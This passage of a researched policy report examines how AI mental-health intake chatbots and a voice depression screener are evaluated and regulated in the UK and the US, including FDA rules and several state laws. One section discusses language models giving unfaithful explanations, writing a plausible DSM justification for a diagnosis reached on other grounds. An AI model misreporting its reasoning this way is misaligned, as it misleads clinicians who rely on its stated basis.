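| Wysa randomised trial | Wysa and other referrals | 100 | July 2025 |

Limbic does not appear to have published results in 2026 from its intake studies. Its *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (March 2026) describes research on AI systems that deliver therapy.

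NICE's list of data to collect includes waiting times, attendance and licence fees, but not missed risk. Safety assurance appears only as a product detail to record and a cost to count. The planned studies are unlikely to fill the gap by themselves. The largest excludes people in crisis, according to Veeva's copy of its registration, *Evaluation of a conversational information collection tool to access talk therapy*. Wysa's trial is too small to measure how often a rare risk goes undetected.

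### Device classes, DTAC and the regulator's plans

UK law classifies medical devices by the risk of their intended use. The manufacturer of a device in Class I, the lowest-risk class, usually declares for itself that the device meets the rules. A Class IIa device also needs a review by an independent body. Wysa's chatbot is in Class I and Limbic Access is in Class IIa. Carrington says that the auditing company SGS reviewed evidence from more than 60,000 referrals before Limbic Access received its certificate.

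NICE says that software that processes patient data to aid diagnosis can be Class I, but software that could make a direct diagnosis is likely to be Class IIa. Limbic argued that Wysa's chatbot belonged in the higher class because it helps staff sort referrals and writes reports for clinicians. NICE asked the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, and it confirmed that Class I was correct. The European Union's newer rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa, so the same product might need a higher class there.

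A higher class means more outside scrutiny, but it does not guarantee that a product misses few patients. Neither does approval under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's basic standard for digital products, which NICE requires for both chatbots. DTAC covers clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. It requires companies to have a process for managing hazards but sets no minimum sensitivity for a suicide-risk flag.

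The MHRA is still developing its policy on digital mental health products. In November 2025 it announced £2 million from the charity Wellcome for joint work with NICE until autumn 2028. The plans include an "AI airlock" for mental health, in which companies can test products with the regulator before wider use in the NHS. Patients and clinicians can already report problems through the Yellow Card scheme, which covers side effects of medicines and faults in devices. However, many people do not know that it also covers mental health software, and they can report a missed risk only if they discover it.

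### How low is the risk?

NICE's committee judged the risk of using the chatbots to be low, noting that they are optional, that users are satisfied with them and that they do not make clinical judgements independently of a health professional. The companies said that their products do not automatically exclude people. This argument is reasonable for a missed diagnosis, because if Limbic Access fails to suggest panic disorder, the patient still speaks to a clinician, who may recognise it.

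A risk flag is different because it affects what happens before the assessment. Of the 433 people who answered NICE's survey, 64% had waited less than three months for an assessment, 27% had waited three to 12 months, and 10% had waited more than a year. Those respondents may not be typical, and official figures show shorter waits. Among people who finished treatment in May 2026, 87% had waited less than six weeks to enter the service. But even six weeks is far too long for someone who is planning suicide.

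An average service might receive about 6,000 chatbot referrals a year, based on NICE's estimates. Nobody has published the percentage of these people who need urgent contact or the percentage of those the software flags, so the figures here are invented. If 2% needed urgent contact and the software flagged 95% of them, it would miss six people a year in that service, and about 370 across the 62 or so services that made up Limbic's 40% share. Paper forms and administrators also miss people, so a chatbot might well reduce the total. But it may also replace a phone call in which a member of staff would have heard that someone was in distress.

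High satisfaction with an intake chatbot is little evidence that it is safe for people who need urgent help. In one Limbic survey of 17,931 users, 94% found the referral process helpful, but 0.8%, or about 140 people, found it unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention. It is not clear how many were in danger or how quickly staff contacted them. NICE's reviewers found no evidence quantifying possible harms, but this does not show that harm is rare.

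The risk level in Limbic's report could also be a problem because NICE advises against using risk categories to decide who gets treatment. A service could use a high risk level to bring an urgent call forward, but should not treat a low one as a reason to let someone wait.

Talking Therapies could measure missed risk more easily than a service that uses software to turn people away. Before opening the chatbot's report, the clinician could ask whether the patient had suicidal thoughts at the time of the referral, and the service could then check whether the software had flagged that patient. Some people will not attend or will not remember, so staff should also phone a random sample of unflagged people within a day or two of their referral. As with Ash, showing that the software misses fewer than 5% of people at risk would require about 60 such people, and the software would have to flag all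 of them. If 2% of people need urgent contact, an average service would receive about 60 of them through the chatbot in about six months.

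## Kintsugi's depression screener and the FDA's requirements for new devices

Limbic Access reached patients in England after an outside auditor certified it. Kintsugi, a start-up in Berkeley, California, spent four years preparing a depression screener for the equivalent American review, by the FDA, and closed in February 2026 without an authorised product. Its software analyses features of a person's voice, such as tone, energy and rhythm, and ignores the words. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, describes a program that needs about 20 seconds of speech, runs in the background of a phone or video appointment without the patient noticing, and prompts the clinician to ask more questions.

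### The De Novo route

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including, with some exemptions, software whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Kintsugi had nothing to compare its product with, so it chose De Novo review, the route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA (2025) has told developers that new diagnostic devices for mental health may need this route.

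When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and sets "special controls" for it, which can include clinical testing and labelling. Later products of the same kind can use the 510(k) procedure but must meet the same controls. A weak standard for the first voice screener would therefore have applied to its competitors too.

Before filing, a company can ask the FDA for feedback on its plans. Kintsugi had four such meetings, each lasting an hour.

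| Year | Topics, according to Kintsugi |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether De Novo was the right route; the reference standard |
| 2023 | The device's stated use; the reference standard; pilot results; design of the main trial |
| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity; the statistical plan; how to settle uncertain diagnoses |
| 2025 | Usefulness in the clinic; repeatability; whether users understand the device |

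The FDA almost certainly never had an application from Kintsugi to approve or refuse, although accounts differ. Chang's slides refer to a study "in its FDA De Novo submission", as if the company had already applied. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, writes that Kintsugi failed to secure clearance in time, which a reader could take for a refusal. But the FDA's official minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), describe the submission as "upcoming" on 6 November 2025, three months before the company closed. Hart adds that the money ran out while Kintsugi was waiting for its final submission, and the regulatory consultancy Innolitics states in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that the company never filed. Chang's closure statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, mentions neither an application nor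 a decision.

### 71% sensitivity, measured against a questionnaire

The main published figures come from *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025). Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned part of it. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media, asked them to complete the PHQ-9 and recorded their answers to "How was your day?" They trained the software on 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others. Measured against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, the software had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%.

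These figures show how well the software predicts a questionnaire score, not a diagnosis. The PHQ-9 finds about 85 of every 100 depressed people. If the voice carried no information about depression beyond what the questionnaire captures, the software would flag 71.3% of those 85 and 26.5% of the 15 the questionnaire misses, or about 65 in all. By the same reasoning, its specificity would be about 67%. The true figures could be better, because people may reveal something in their voice that they leave off a form, but only a comparison with diagnostic interviews could show this.

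The test also depended on usable recordings. The researchers first removed incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent entries and other ineligible people. Of the 21,472 people who remained, 6,574 (31%) had invalid audio. Half of the recordings in the final test contained at least 58 seconds of speech, and none had less than 25, so the study does not establish how accurate the software is from 20 seconds of speech.

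About 45% of the participants had a positive PHQ-9, far more than in an ordinary clinic. In a group of 1,000 people where 100 have a positive PHQ-9, the software would find 71 of them and wrongly flag about 239 others. That means 23% of its positive results would be correct, compared with 39% for the PHQ-9 when it is judged against a diagnosis at the same 10% base rate.

Sensitivity was 74% in women and 59% in men, while specificity was 69% in women and 84% in men. Sensitivity was also lower, and specificity higher, in people aged 60 or over than in younger people. This pattern is expected when software gives one group lower scores but applies the same threshold to everyone. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too few men, or may have learned to associate a masculine voice with being well.

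### The trial that was meant to settle the question

Kintsugi also planned to test the software against the SCID. It ran one pilot with 132 people, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*, and registered a larger one. In the first pilot, the software analysed recordings of the SCID interviews. People may sound different when a psychiatrist asks about their symptoms than when they book an appointment, so good results might not have carried over to the product's normal use.

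The main trial was to enrol up to 1,000 adults between March and November 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*. Kintsugi does not appear to have published accuracy results from this trial or the pilots. Copies of the trial register still list the main trial as enrolling, but the entry may be out of date.

According to MedPath's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, the trial's target was a lower confidence limit of at least 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. With 300 depressed people in the analysis, the observed sensitivity would need to be about 75% to meet that target. The version that Mazur and colleagues tested had a lower limit of 69.0% for sensitivity, so it would have narrowly missed the target even with a questionnaire as the reference standard.

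Other parts of the design made the software's task easier. The analysis counted only people whose reference diagnosis was highly certain and for whom the software gave a result. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* lists further exclusions, including heavy smokers and people with voice disorders or a past stroke or brain injury, many of whom visit primary care clinics. The trial also admitted only English speakers, although Chang called the software "language-agnostic".

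### Does unreliable diagnosis limit measurable accuracy?

Chang argued that no screener could score much higher, because the diagnosis used to judge it is unreliable. According to the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), she said that the SCID has a kappa of 0.28 and that even a perfect model would therefore show a sensitivity and specificity of only 75%.

The formula for kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

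kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two clinicians each interview the same 100 people and each diagnose depression in 50. They agree that 32 people are depressed and that 32 are not, so they agree 64% of the time. If each had assigned their 50 diagnoses at random, they would be expected to agree 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.28.

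Now suppose that half of the people really are depressed and that each clinician is right with probability *a*, whether or not the other is right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.64, which gives *a* ≈ 0.76.

Even a screener that was always right would match one clinician's diagnosis only 76% of the time. Chang's arithmetic is sound. With an observed ceiling of 76%, a trial that needed about 75% agreement to succeed would leave the software almost no room for error.

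The weak point is the 0.28 figure, for which Chang gave no source. It matches the figure for major depression in the field trials of DSM-5, the current edition of the manual. Clinicians in those trials used their ordinary diagnostic interviews, not the SCID. The SCID studies described earlier found kappas between 0.56 and 0.81. If the 0.28 comes from the field trials, it reflects the disagreement between clinicians that structured interviews were designed to reduce.

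The ceiling also depends on the base rate. If clinicians diagnose the right number of people overall and make their errors independently, a perfect screener would have a measured sensitivity of

base rate + (1 − base rate) × √kappa.

| Kappa between interviews | Ceiling at a 50% base rate (sensitivity, specificity) | Ceiling at a 10% base rate (sensitivity, specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (Chang's figure) | 76%, 76% | 58%, 95% |
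| 0.56 (lowest SCID figure) | 87%, 87% | 77%, 97% |
| 0.81 (highest SCID figure) | 95%, 95% | 91%, 99% |

At a 50% base rate, then, a good screener judged against the SCID could comfortably reach the target. Chang's point is stronger at a 10% base rate, where the ceiling on sensitivity could be as low as 77%. But Kintsugi's main trial recruited people who said that something had disrupted their daily lives, so its base rate was probably well above 10%.

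Two clinicians can also make the same mistake, for example when a patient hides the same symptom from both. Their agreement would then overstate their accuracy, and the true ceiling would be lower than the table suggests. But if a patient improves between the two interviews, both diagnoses could be right even though they differ.

Researchers can raise the ceiling by having several clinicians assess each person and settle their disagreements. They can also leave out people whose diagnosis remains doubtful, as Kintsugi planned to do, but those people often have mild or unusual symptoms and are the hardest to screen. A trial that does this should report how many people it left out and how the software classified them. Errors in the SCID cannot explain the published 71% and 74%, because Mazur and colleagues did not use it.

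### People who get no result

Kintsugi's software did not always give a positive or negative result. In the published test, it returned "Further Evaluation Recommended" for 920 of the 4,456 people, about 21%, and Mazur and colleagues excluded them when calculating sensitivity and specificity. If positive PHQ-9 scores were as common among those 920 people as among the others, the software flagged about 57% of everyone with a positive score, gave a negative result for 23% and gave neither result for the rest.

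Leaving out uncertain cases raises reported accuracy without improving the software. Suppose the software is right about 80% of the clearest 65% of cases and 55% of the rest. Its accuracy across all cases is 71%, but a company that reports only the clear ones can advertise 80%. *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the description of the model Kintsugi later released, explains how users can choose the share of people who get no result, and one of its examples allows up to 35%.

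Chang told the FDA's committee that a rate of 35% would still be a great improvement, because clinicians now screen patients in fewer than 4% of American primary care visits. Suppose 1,000 people speak to the software, 100 of them are depressed, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 75% among those who get a result.

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 146 |
| Cleared | 16 | 439 |
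| No result | 35 | 315 |

The software finds 49 of the 100 depressed people, rather than 75. Chang proposed giving a paper questionnaire to those without a result. If all 350 of them completed one such questionnaire, the PHQ-9, the clinic would find about 30 more cases. In total, it would find 79 cases and wrongly flag 193 people. Giving everyone the PHQ-9 would find 85 cases and wrongly flag 135 people. Using the voice software first would therefore spare 650 people the form, but the clinic would miss 6 more cases and wrongly flag 58 more people.

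That could be a worthwhile trade-off for a clinic that would otherwise screen almost nobody. However, the 4% is a share of visits, not the share of depressed people who are found. The general practitioners in the meta-analysis described earlier recognised 47% of cases, and the software would find some of those same cases again. Chang's "15X increase" compares a program that every patient uses with a questionnaire that few patients receive, and a clinic could close much of that gap by handing out the questionnaire more often.

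### Was the FDA too slow?

Kintsugi's supporters think its screener was useful but ran out of time. Chang said that each round of feedback took a hundred days or more, and Hart reports that government shutdowns caused further delays. Chang also told Hart that the company had spent much of its time teaching the regulator about AI. Hart adds that the rules are better suited to products with a fixed design than to software that keeps improving. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, puts the cost of the regulatory work at $16 million, while Chang says the company spent $30 million in all. Innolitics argues that the FDA should also weigh the harm to patients whose conditions go undetected while a device awaits a decision. It adds that Kintsugi could have avoided the expense by marketing a wellness product, as other companies do.

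The opposing view is that the FDA asked for information any clinic would want. Seven years after the company was founded, nobody outside it could tell how often the software's results matched a diagnosis. The main trial was not due to start until March 2025, and at the hearing in November Chang said its results were still to come. A faster regulator might have brought the trial forward, but it would still have needed the results to make a sound decision.

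Kintsugi might have run out of money even if the FDA had authorised its device. Innolitics itself lists companies that failed after authorisation, including Pear Therapeutics, which had three authorised products and reported $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses. Innolitics says these companies failed because insurers want evidence from everyday care, which companies cannot afford to collect after paying for the trials the FDA requires. It therefore proposes a smaller study before authorisation and much more monitoring afterwards.

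For a screener, this would postpone the most important question, which is how many cases it misses. Everyday use does not reveal missed cases unless someone interviews a sample of the people the software cleared. A company could do that after authorisation, but patients would already be relying on the software's negative results. The criticism of the FDA's pace is reasonable. Discussion of the reference standard took up parts of at least two annual meetings, and earlier agreement would have helped. The claim that the delay kept an effective screener from patients has much less support, because there is no public evidence that the screener was effective.

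Kintsugi released most of its technology for anyone to use. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that another company would struggle to get a product authorised using the release alone, because open releases often lack the records of training and testing that regulators expect. Hart also writes that employers or insurers could use the model on people without clinical safeguards, though Chang thinks underuse is the more realistic risk.

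### The advisory committee of November 2025

Chang was speaking at a public hearing of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts meeting to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Kintsugi's software did not hold conversations, but the committee's advice is directly relevant to AI interviewers. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health.

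The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical device that the agency asked the committee to consider. A doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depression. The patient refuses therapy but is willing to try software, so the doctor prescribes a language model that imitates a conversation with a therapist, for use at home. The FDA then removed safeguards from the scenario one at a time. First, the manufacturer sells the device without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis. Next, the device diagnoses and treats depression with no clinician involved. Finally, the manufacturer extends this use to several conditions related to sadness.

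Autonomous diagnosis is the step that matters for screening and interviewing. According to the minutes, members considered the risk substantially greater at this step because a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which current AI could not do reliably. They wanted the device to agree closely with clinicians, undergo extensive randomised trials, and be able to stop or bring in a human when uncertain. The summary published within a day of the meeting is milder. It mentions potential benefits for diagnosis and greater concern about moderate and severe depression, but does not rule out autonomous use.

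"Close agreement with clinicians" would need a precise definition. If two clinicians conducting ordinary interviews agree with a kappa of 0.28, software could agree with one of them as well as the other does and still be wrong about many patients. A developer would do better to use structured interviews and more than one clinician.

The committee advised developers to include false negatives and adverse events in their statistical analyses. According to the minutes, this includes false-negative rates for safety events. For an AI interviewer, those false negatives would include every case in which a patient mentioned suicide and received no follow-up.

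Members wanted trials with few exclusions, participants who resemble real patients, and measures of daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. Evaluation should begin with a clinician supervising the device. Before a company removes that supervision, independent investigators should show that the device does as well without it. Members also objected to comparing treatments with a waiting list, since almost any attention may look better than none.

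**Monitoring.** After release, developers should keep collecting the kinds of evidence they gathered in trials, watch for declining performance, give patients and clinicians a way to report harm, and check that people are not using the device for untested purposes. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the hearing that developers should also analyse possible changes in performance before authorisation.

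Some committee members were sceptical of human oversight. The cardiologist Tom Maddox argued that reminding people they were using a machine would not overcome automation bias, and that regulators might have to limit what the software could do. The psychiatrist Omer Liran asked how to stop companies from promising human reviewers and then hiring too few.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care in the week of 19 August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The same model could therefore face different requirements in different products. The FDA has not classified psychiatric screeners or interviewers this way, but they would probably fall roughly as follows.

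| Use | Autonomy | Likely consequence of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Screener prompts a clinician who assesses everyone | Low | The clinician may still recognise the illness |
| Screener decides who gets an assessment | High | Nobody may assess the person |
| AI interviewer gathers information before a clinician's interview | Medium, because it chooses the questions | The clinician can ask again, but a suicidal patient may have to wait |
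| AI interviewer diagnoses without a clinician | Very high | An ill or suicidal person may go without care |

Kintsugi described its product as belonging in the first row. In a clinic with no time to question the people the product cleared, the same software would have belonged in the second row, so a company should have to show how clinics actually use its results.

The paper also envisages developers first testing the software's competence at its tasks and then confirming the results in clinical use. For an AI interviewer, the first stage could use simulated patients with known histories, including some who mention suicide indirectly and some who are well. The second stage would need real patients, whom clinicians would also interview independently.

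Many products also rely on a language model that another company supplies and updates. Even an update that improves the model in general can make a screener's threshold unsuitable, because two models that rank people almost equally well may flag very different numbers of them at the same threshold. After each change, a developer would need to repeat the competence tests, reset the threshold and decide whether the change was large enough to require new clinical evidence. The FDA already allows companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how they will be tested, so that companies do not need a new authorisation each time.

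The paper is not guidance, and companies do not have to follow it. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA does not appear to have issued guidance based on the paper since. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI devices on the FDA's list in late September, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

The route to market may be changing faster than the guidance. According to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (September 2026), the federal government is letting medical AI reach patients before its makers have proved it safe. If that included psychiatric screeners, a company in Kintsugi's position could start selling before finishing its main trial, and clinics would have to ask for the missing evidence themselves.

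## Which laws would apply to an AI psychiatric interview

A company can build quite different products from one language model, and the rules for each depend mainly on what the software does and who receives the result. Take an invented product in three versions:

- The note-taker follows a clinician's interview with a patient, writes a summary and suggests possible diagnoses to the clinician.
- The intake interviewer questions the patient before the appointment and sends the clinician a report with possible diagnoses.
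- The self-assessment app questions the patient and names the disorder the patient probably has, with no clinician involved.

Few of the relevant laws mention psychiatric interviews, so some of the answers depend on how regulators and courts will read general terms.

### The American exemption for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient. In 2016 Congress exempted some of it from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it reads the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies which products the agency intends to regulate. Exempt software has to meet all four of these criteria:

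1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

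What a patient says about sleep and mood is medical information, but analysing the sound of the patient's voice can make software a regulated device. One of the FDA's examples of such a device analyses recordings of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis. Software that judged depression from tone and rhythm, as Kintsugi's did, would almost certainly fail the first criterion too. The guidance has no example of software that records speech only to transcribe it, but the note-taker probably passes that criterion if it analyses only the words.

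The patient's words can also cause difficulty, because their relevance to patient care needs support from accepted sources such as textbooks and guidelines. "I don't enjoy anything any more" easily meets this requirement, since loss of interest is a DSM criterion for depression. A statistical pattern in word meanings, like the one researchers used to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy people, might not meet it. A language model could be using both without its developer knowing.

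### One diagnosis or several

The third criterion allows a list of possible diagnoses, even a ranked one. Software that gives a single answer normally fails this criterion, because the FDA regards a specific diagnosis as a directive. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the guidance's examples is software that gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, and leaves the clinician to revise and finalise it.

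Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without new legislation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, therefore overstates the change when it describes the software as falling outside device regulation. Another law firm, Covington, points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

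That decision would often be hard in psychiatry. If nobody has asked about a past manic episode, bipolar disorder is not highly improbable, even when the signs of depression are clear. The note-taker's developer would be safer offering a ranked list of possible diagnoses and showing which questions the interview left unanswered.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician who has to act at once has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and sends an alarm. An alert that a patient has just described a suicide plan is very similar. If the note-taker included such an alert, the alert would almost certainly be a device function, but the summary could stay exempt, because the FDA can regulate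 one function of a product and not another.

The guidance does not define how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. The FDA is willing to forgo oversight of some software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not of software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The Vanderbilt model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and a developer could not tell from these examples how the FDA would treat it.

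A note-taker without a suicide alert may need no FDA review, but adding one brings in the device rules. Companies therefore have an incentive to leave the alert out. That might be reasonable when a clinician is in the room, but it would be unsafe for the intake interviewer, which may be talking to someone in danger while the clinic is closed.

None of the FDA's examples involves software that questions patients itself, as the intake interviewer does. Even if the agency accepted that the report to the clinician was exempt, the exemption would not cover advice to the patient, such as a suggestion to call a crisis line. If a clinic used the report alone to decide who got an appointment, the software would be replacing the clinician's judgement, contrary to the third criterion. A report sent to an administrator would not be exempt either, because the exemption covers only recommendations to licensed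 or similarly authorised professionals.

### Whether the clinician sees the real basis

The fourth criterion is the hardest for language models to meet, because it assumes that the software can show why it made a recommendation. In the invented example earlier, a clinician who checked the quotation from Screener B would have reviewed a plausible reason for the recommendation, but not its actual basis.

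One of the FDA's examples supports this reading. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the clinician has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". An unfaithful explanation also hides those variables, and it is harder to notice than a missing one.

Even so, the guidance does not ask developers to test whether explanations are faithful. It recommends that they:

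- state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients;
- identify the information it needs;
- describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm;
- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing.

The only test it mentions for this criterion is usability testing, which some developers "may need" to perform. Such testing can show that clinicians understand an explanation, but not that the explanation is true. An unfaithful explanation could easily score higher than an accurate one if it were better written.

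A developer could object that "basis" means the medical sources and the patient's details, not the inner workings of a model. The FDA's example of acceptable software for kidney failure shows the clinician the treatment guidelines and how the patient matches them. The note-taker could likewise show each DSM criterion beside the patient's words. The argument is fair for the note-taker, because the clinician conducted the interview and can reach a diagnosis without knowing how the model reached its own. It is weaker for the intake interviewer, whose report gives the clinician only the answers to questions the model chose.

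A program that follows written rules produces its recommendation by matching the patient to the guideline, but a language model can choose a diagnosis for some other reason and then write an equally neat comparison with the DSM. A developer could reduce this problem by having the model only mark which symptoms the patient reported and letting an ordinary program apply the DSM's rules. The comparison with the DSM would then show how the program reached the diagnosis, and the developer could run removal tests on the model's symptom marking.

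The FDA's guidance names "AI/ML techniques" only once, among the methods a developer might describe to users, so Covington is nearly right to call it silent on AI. The agency also recommends that developers describe the data behind the software, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients. A company that builds on another firm's language model can describe its own validation study but may know little about the text the model was trained on.

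### Software that gives patients the result

The self-assessment app cannot use the exemption, because its recommendations go to patients. The FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device. The guidance includes no new policy on which patient-facing products the agency will not enforce the rules for. According to Covington, the FDA's drafts before the 2022 guidance included a proposal not to enforce the rules for some of these products, but the agency did not adopt it in either the 2022 or the 2026 version.

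The FDA's older policies on mobile apps and low-risk wellness products still apply. A company might call its app a wellness product, but that label poorly fits software that gives people a probable diagnosis of major depression. Like Kintsugi, the company would probably need De Novo review.

### Illinois

American states regulate the practice of health professions, and some have used that power to restrict AI. A company can therefore satisfy the FDA and still break a state law. The best-known of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. Its definition of therapy services includes services to "diagnose" a person's mental health, although news reports usually describe the act as a ban on AI therapy. The definition does not mention intake or screening.

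The Act prohibits anyone from offering these services to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The self-assessment app diagnoses people without a professional, so it falls under this prohibition. A company might try to avoid the prohibition by reporting a "risk score" instead of a diagnosis, or by calling the app educational. But the Act exempts self-help and educational materials only if they do not purport to offer therapy services, and a personal result that names a disorder looks much more like a diagnosis than like educational material.

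Licensed professionals who use AI face separate limits. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". They may have it draft therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if they review and approve the drafts.

**Intake and screening.** Therapeutic communication includes any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose or address a mental health concern. One listed example is talking to clients to understand their "thoughts, emotions, or experiences", which closely describes an intake interview. A psychologist therefore could not use the intake interviewer, even with the client's consent and after reading every transcript. A screening chatbot is in nearly the same position. Its developer could argue that screening only sorts people and does not diagnose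 them, but the definition also covers interactions intended to "address" a concern, and that word is broad.

The Act does not define "detecting mental states," the phrase that matters most for the note-taker. Read broadly, it covers any software that identifies depression from a transcript, and it would even stop a psychologist from using software that sends an alert when a client seems suicidal. Unlike the rule on treatment plans, this one has no exception for results that a professional reviews.

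The Act could also be read more narrowly, because the legislature may have had in mind software that infers emotions from faces and voices, and the Act expressly allows AI to help prepare client records, including therapy notes. Recording that a client reported feeling hopeless is ordinary note-taking, while concluding that the client has major depression is closer to detection. On either reading, a psychologist could probably use the summary if the client received written notice and consented to the use of AI in the recorded session. The suggested diagnoses are a real legal risk, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

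It is unclear how the law applies to psychiatrists. The definition of "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and advanced psychiatric nurses, but its final catch-all category excludes physicians. The limits on using AI bind only licensed professionals, so they may not apply to psychiatrists. But the general prohibition requires a licensed professional to conduct the service. Read literally, it would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. Until someone resolves the question, a hospital can't safely assume that it may lawfully use the software just because its psychiatrists are in charge of it.

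### Nevada and Colorado

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These states' laws differ in what they prohibit. According to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word, while Tennessee's law only forbids advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional.

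The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is in some ways stricter than the Illinois law. It covers diagnosis, treatment and prevention, and explicitly includes psychiatrists among the clinicians it regulates. Companies may not offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This rules out the self-assessment app, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's social workers' association, NASW Nevada, also interprets the ban as covering apps that offer diagnoses. The ban might not cover a general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about depression, because nobody programmed it specifically for that purpose.

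Clinicians in Nevada may use AI in connection with care they provide directly to a patient only for administrative support, which includes managing records and organising session notes. They must independently check those notes for accuracy. The note-taker's summary probably counts as administrative support. Suggesting a diagnosis would be hard to classify that way, and interviewing a patient would be even harder.

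Of the three statutes, only the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* deals directly with intake. It took effect in August 2026, according to DHInsights. It allows clinicians to use AI to collect intake questionnaires, mood ratings and similar structured information, as long as they take responsibility for reviewing the output. A questionnaire chatbot like HopeBot fits this description fairly well.

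Colorado counts diagnosis as part of practising psychotherapy, and it allows AI to engage in therapeutic communication only while the clinician takes part in real time. Reading the transcript the next morning is not enough. A free-form intake interview like PsyCIDRA's would therefore probably need a clinician present, which would remove most of the reason for using the AI interviewer.

Colorado and Illinois both define therapeutic communication to include offering empathy or reassurance to a distressed person. A questionnaire chatbot that responds with sympathy when a patient mentions wanting to die may therefore break the law, but moving on to the next question would repeat one of GPT-4o's worst faults in the Johns Hopkins interviews. Handing the conversation to a human at that point would be the best solution both legally and clinically, though it requires someone to be on duty.

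Colorado is more permissive about suggested diagnoses. AI may generate therapeutic recommendations if the clinician reviews and approves them, and the same rule appears to cover help with diagnosis, so the note-taker could probably operate there. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session, and the clinician may not refuse to treat someone who declines.

For companies that deal directly with the public, the Colorado law restricts claims more than services. A company may not imply that its software provides psychotherapy or that the output is equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The self-assessment app could avoid implying that it provides psychotherapy and still risk breaking the rule on equivalence, since a message naming a probable disorder resembles what a psychologist would provide. FDA authorisation would not solve this, because Colorado's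 exemption for some FDA-authorised products excludes those that diagnose or treat mental disorders.

These laws also affect whether researchers can collect the evidence needed before clinical use. Colorado exempts research overseen by an ethics board, provided that nobody uses the software on patients outside the study. DHInsights describes a similar exception in Vermont. The Illinois Act has no research exemption, although a bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited one for clinical research. Without an exemption, an Illinois psychologist comparing the intake interviewer with a SCID might break the law by letting the software talk to clients.

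### Device law in the European Union

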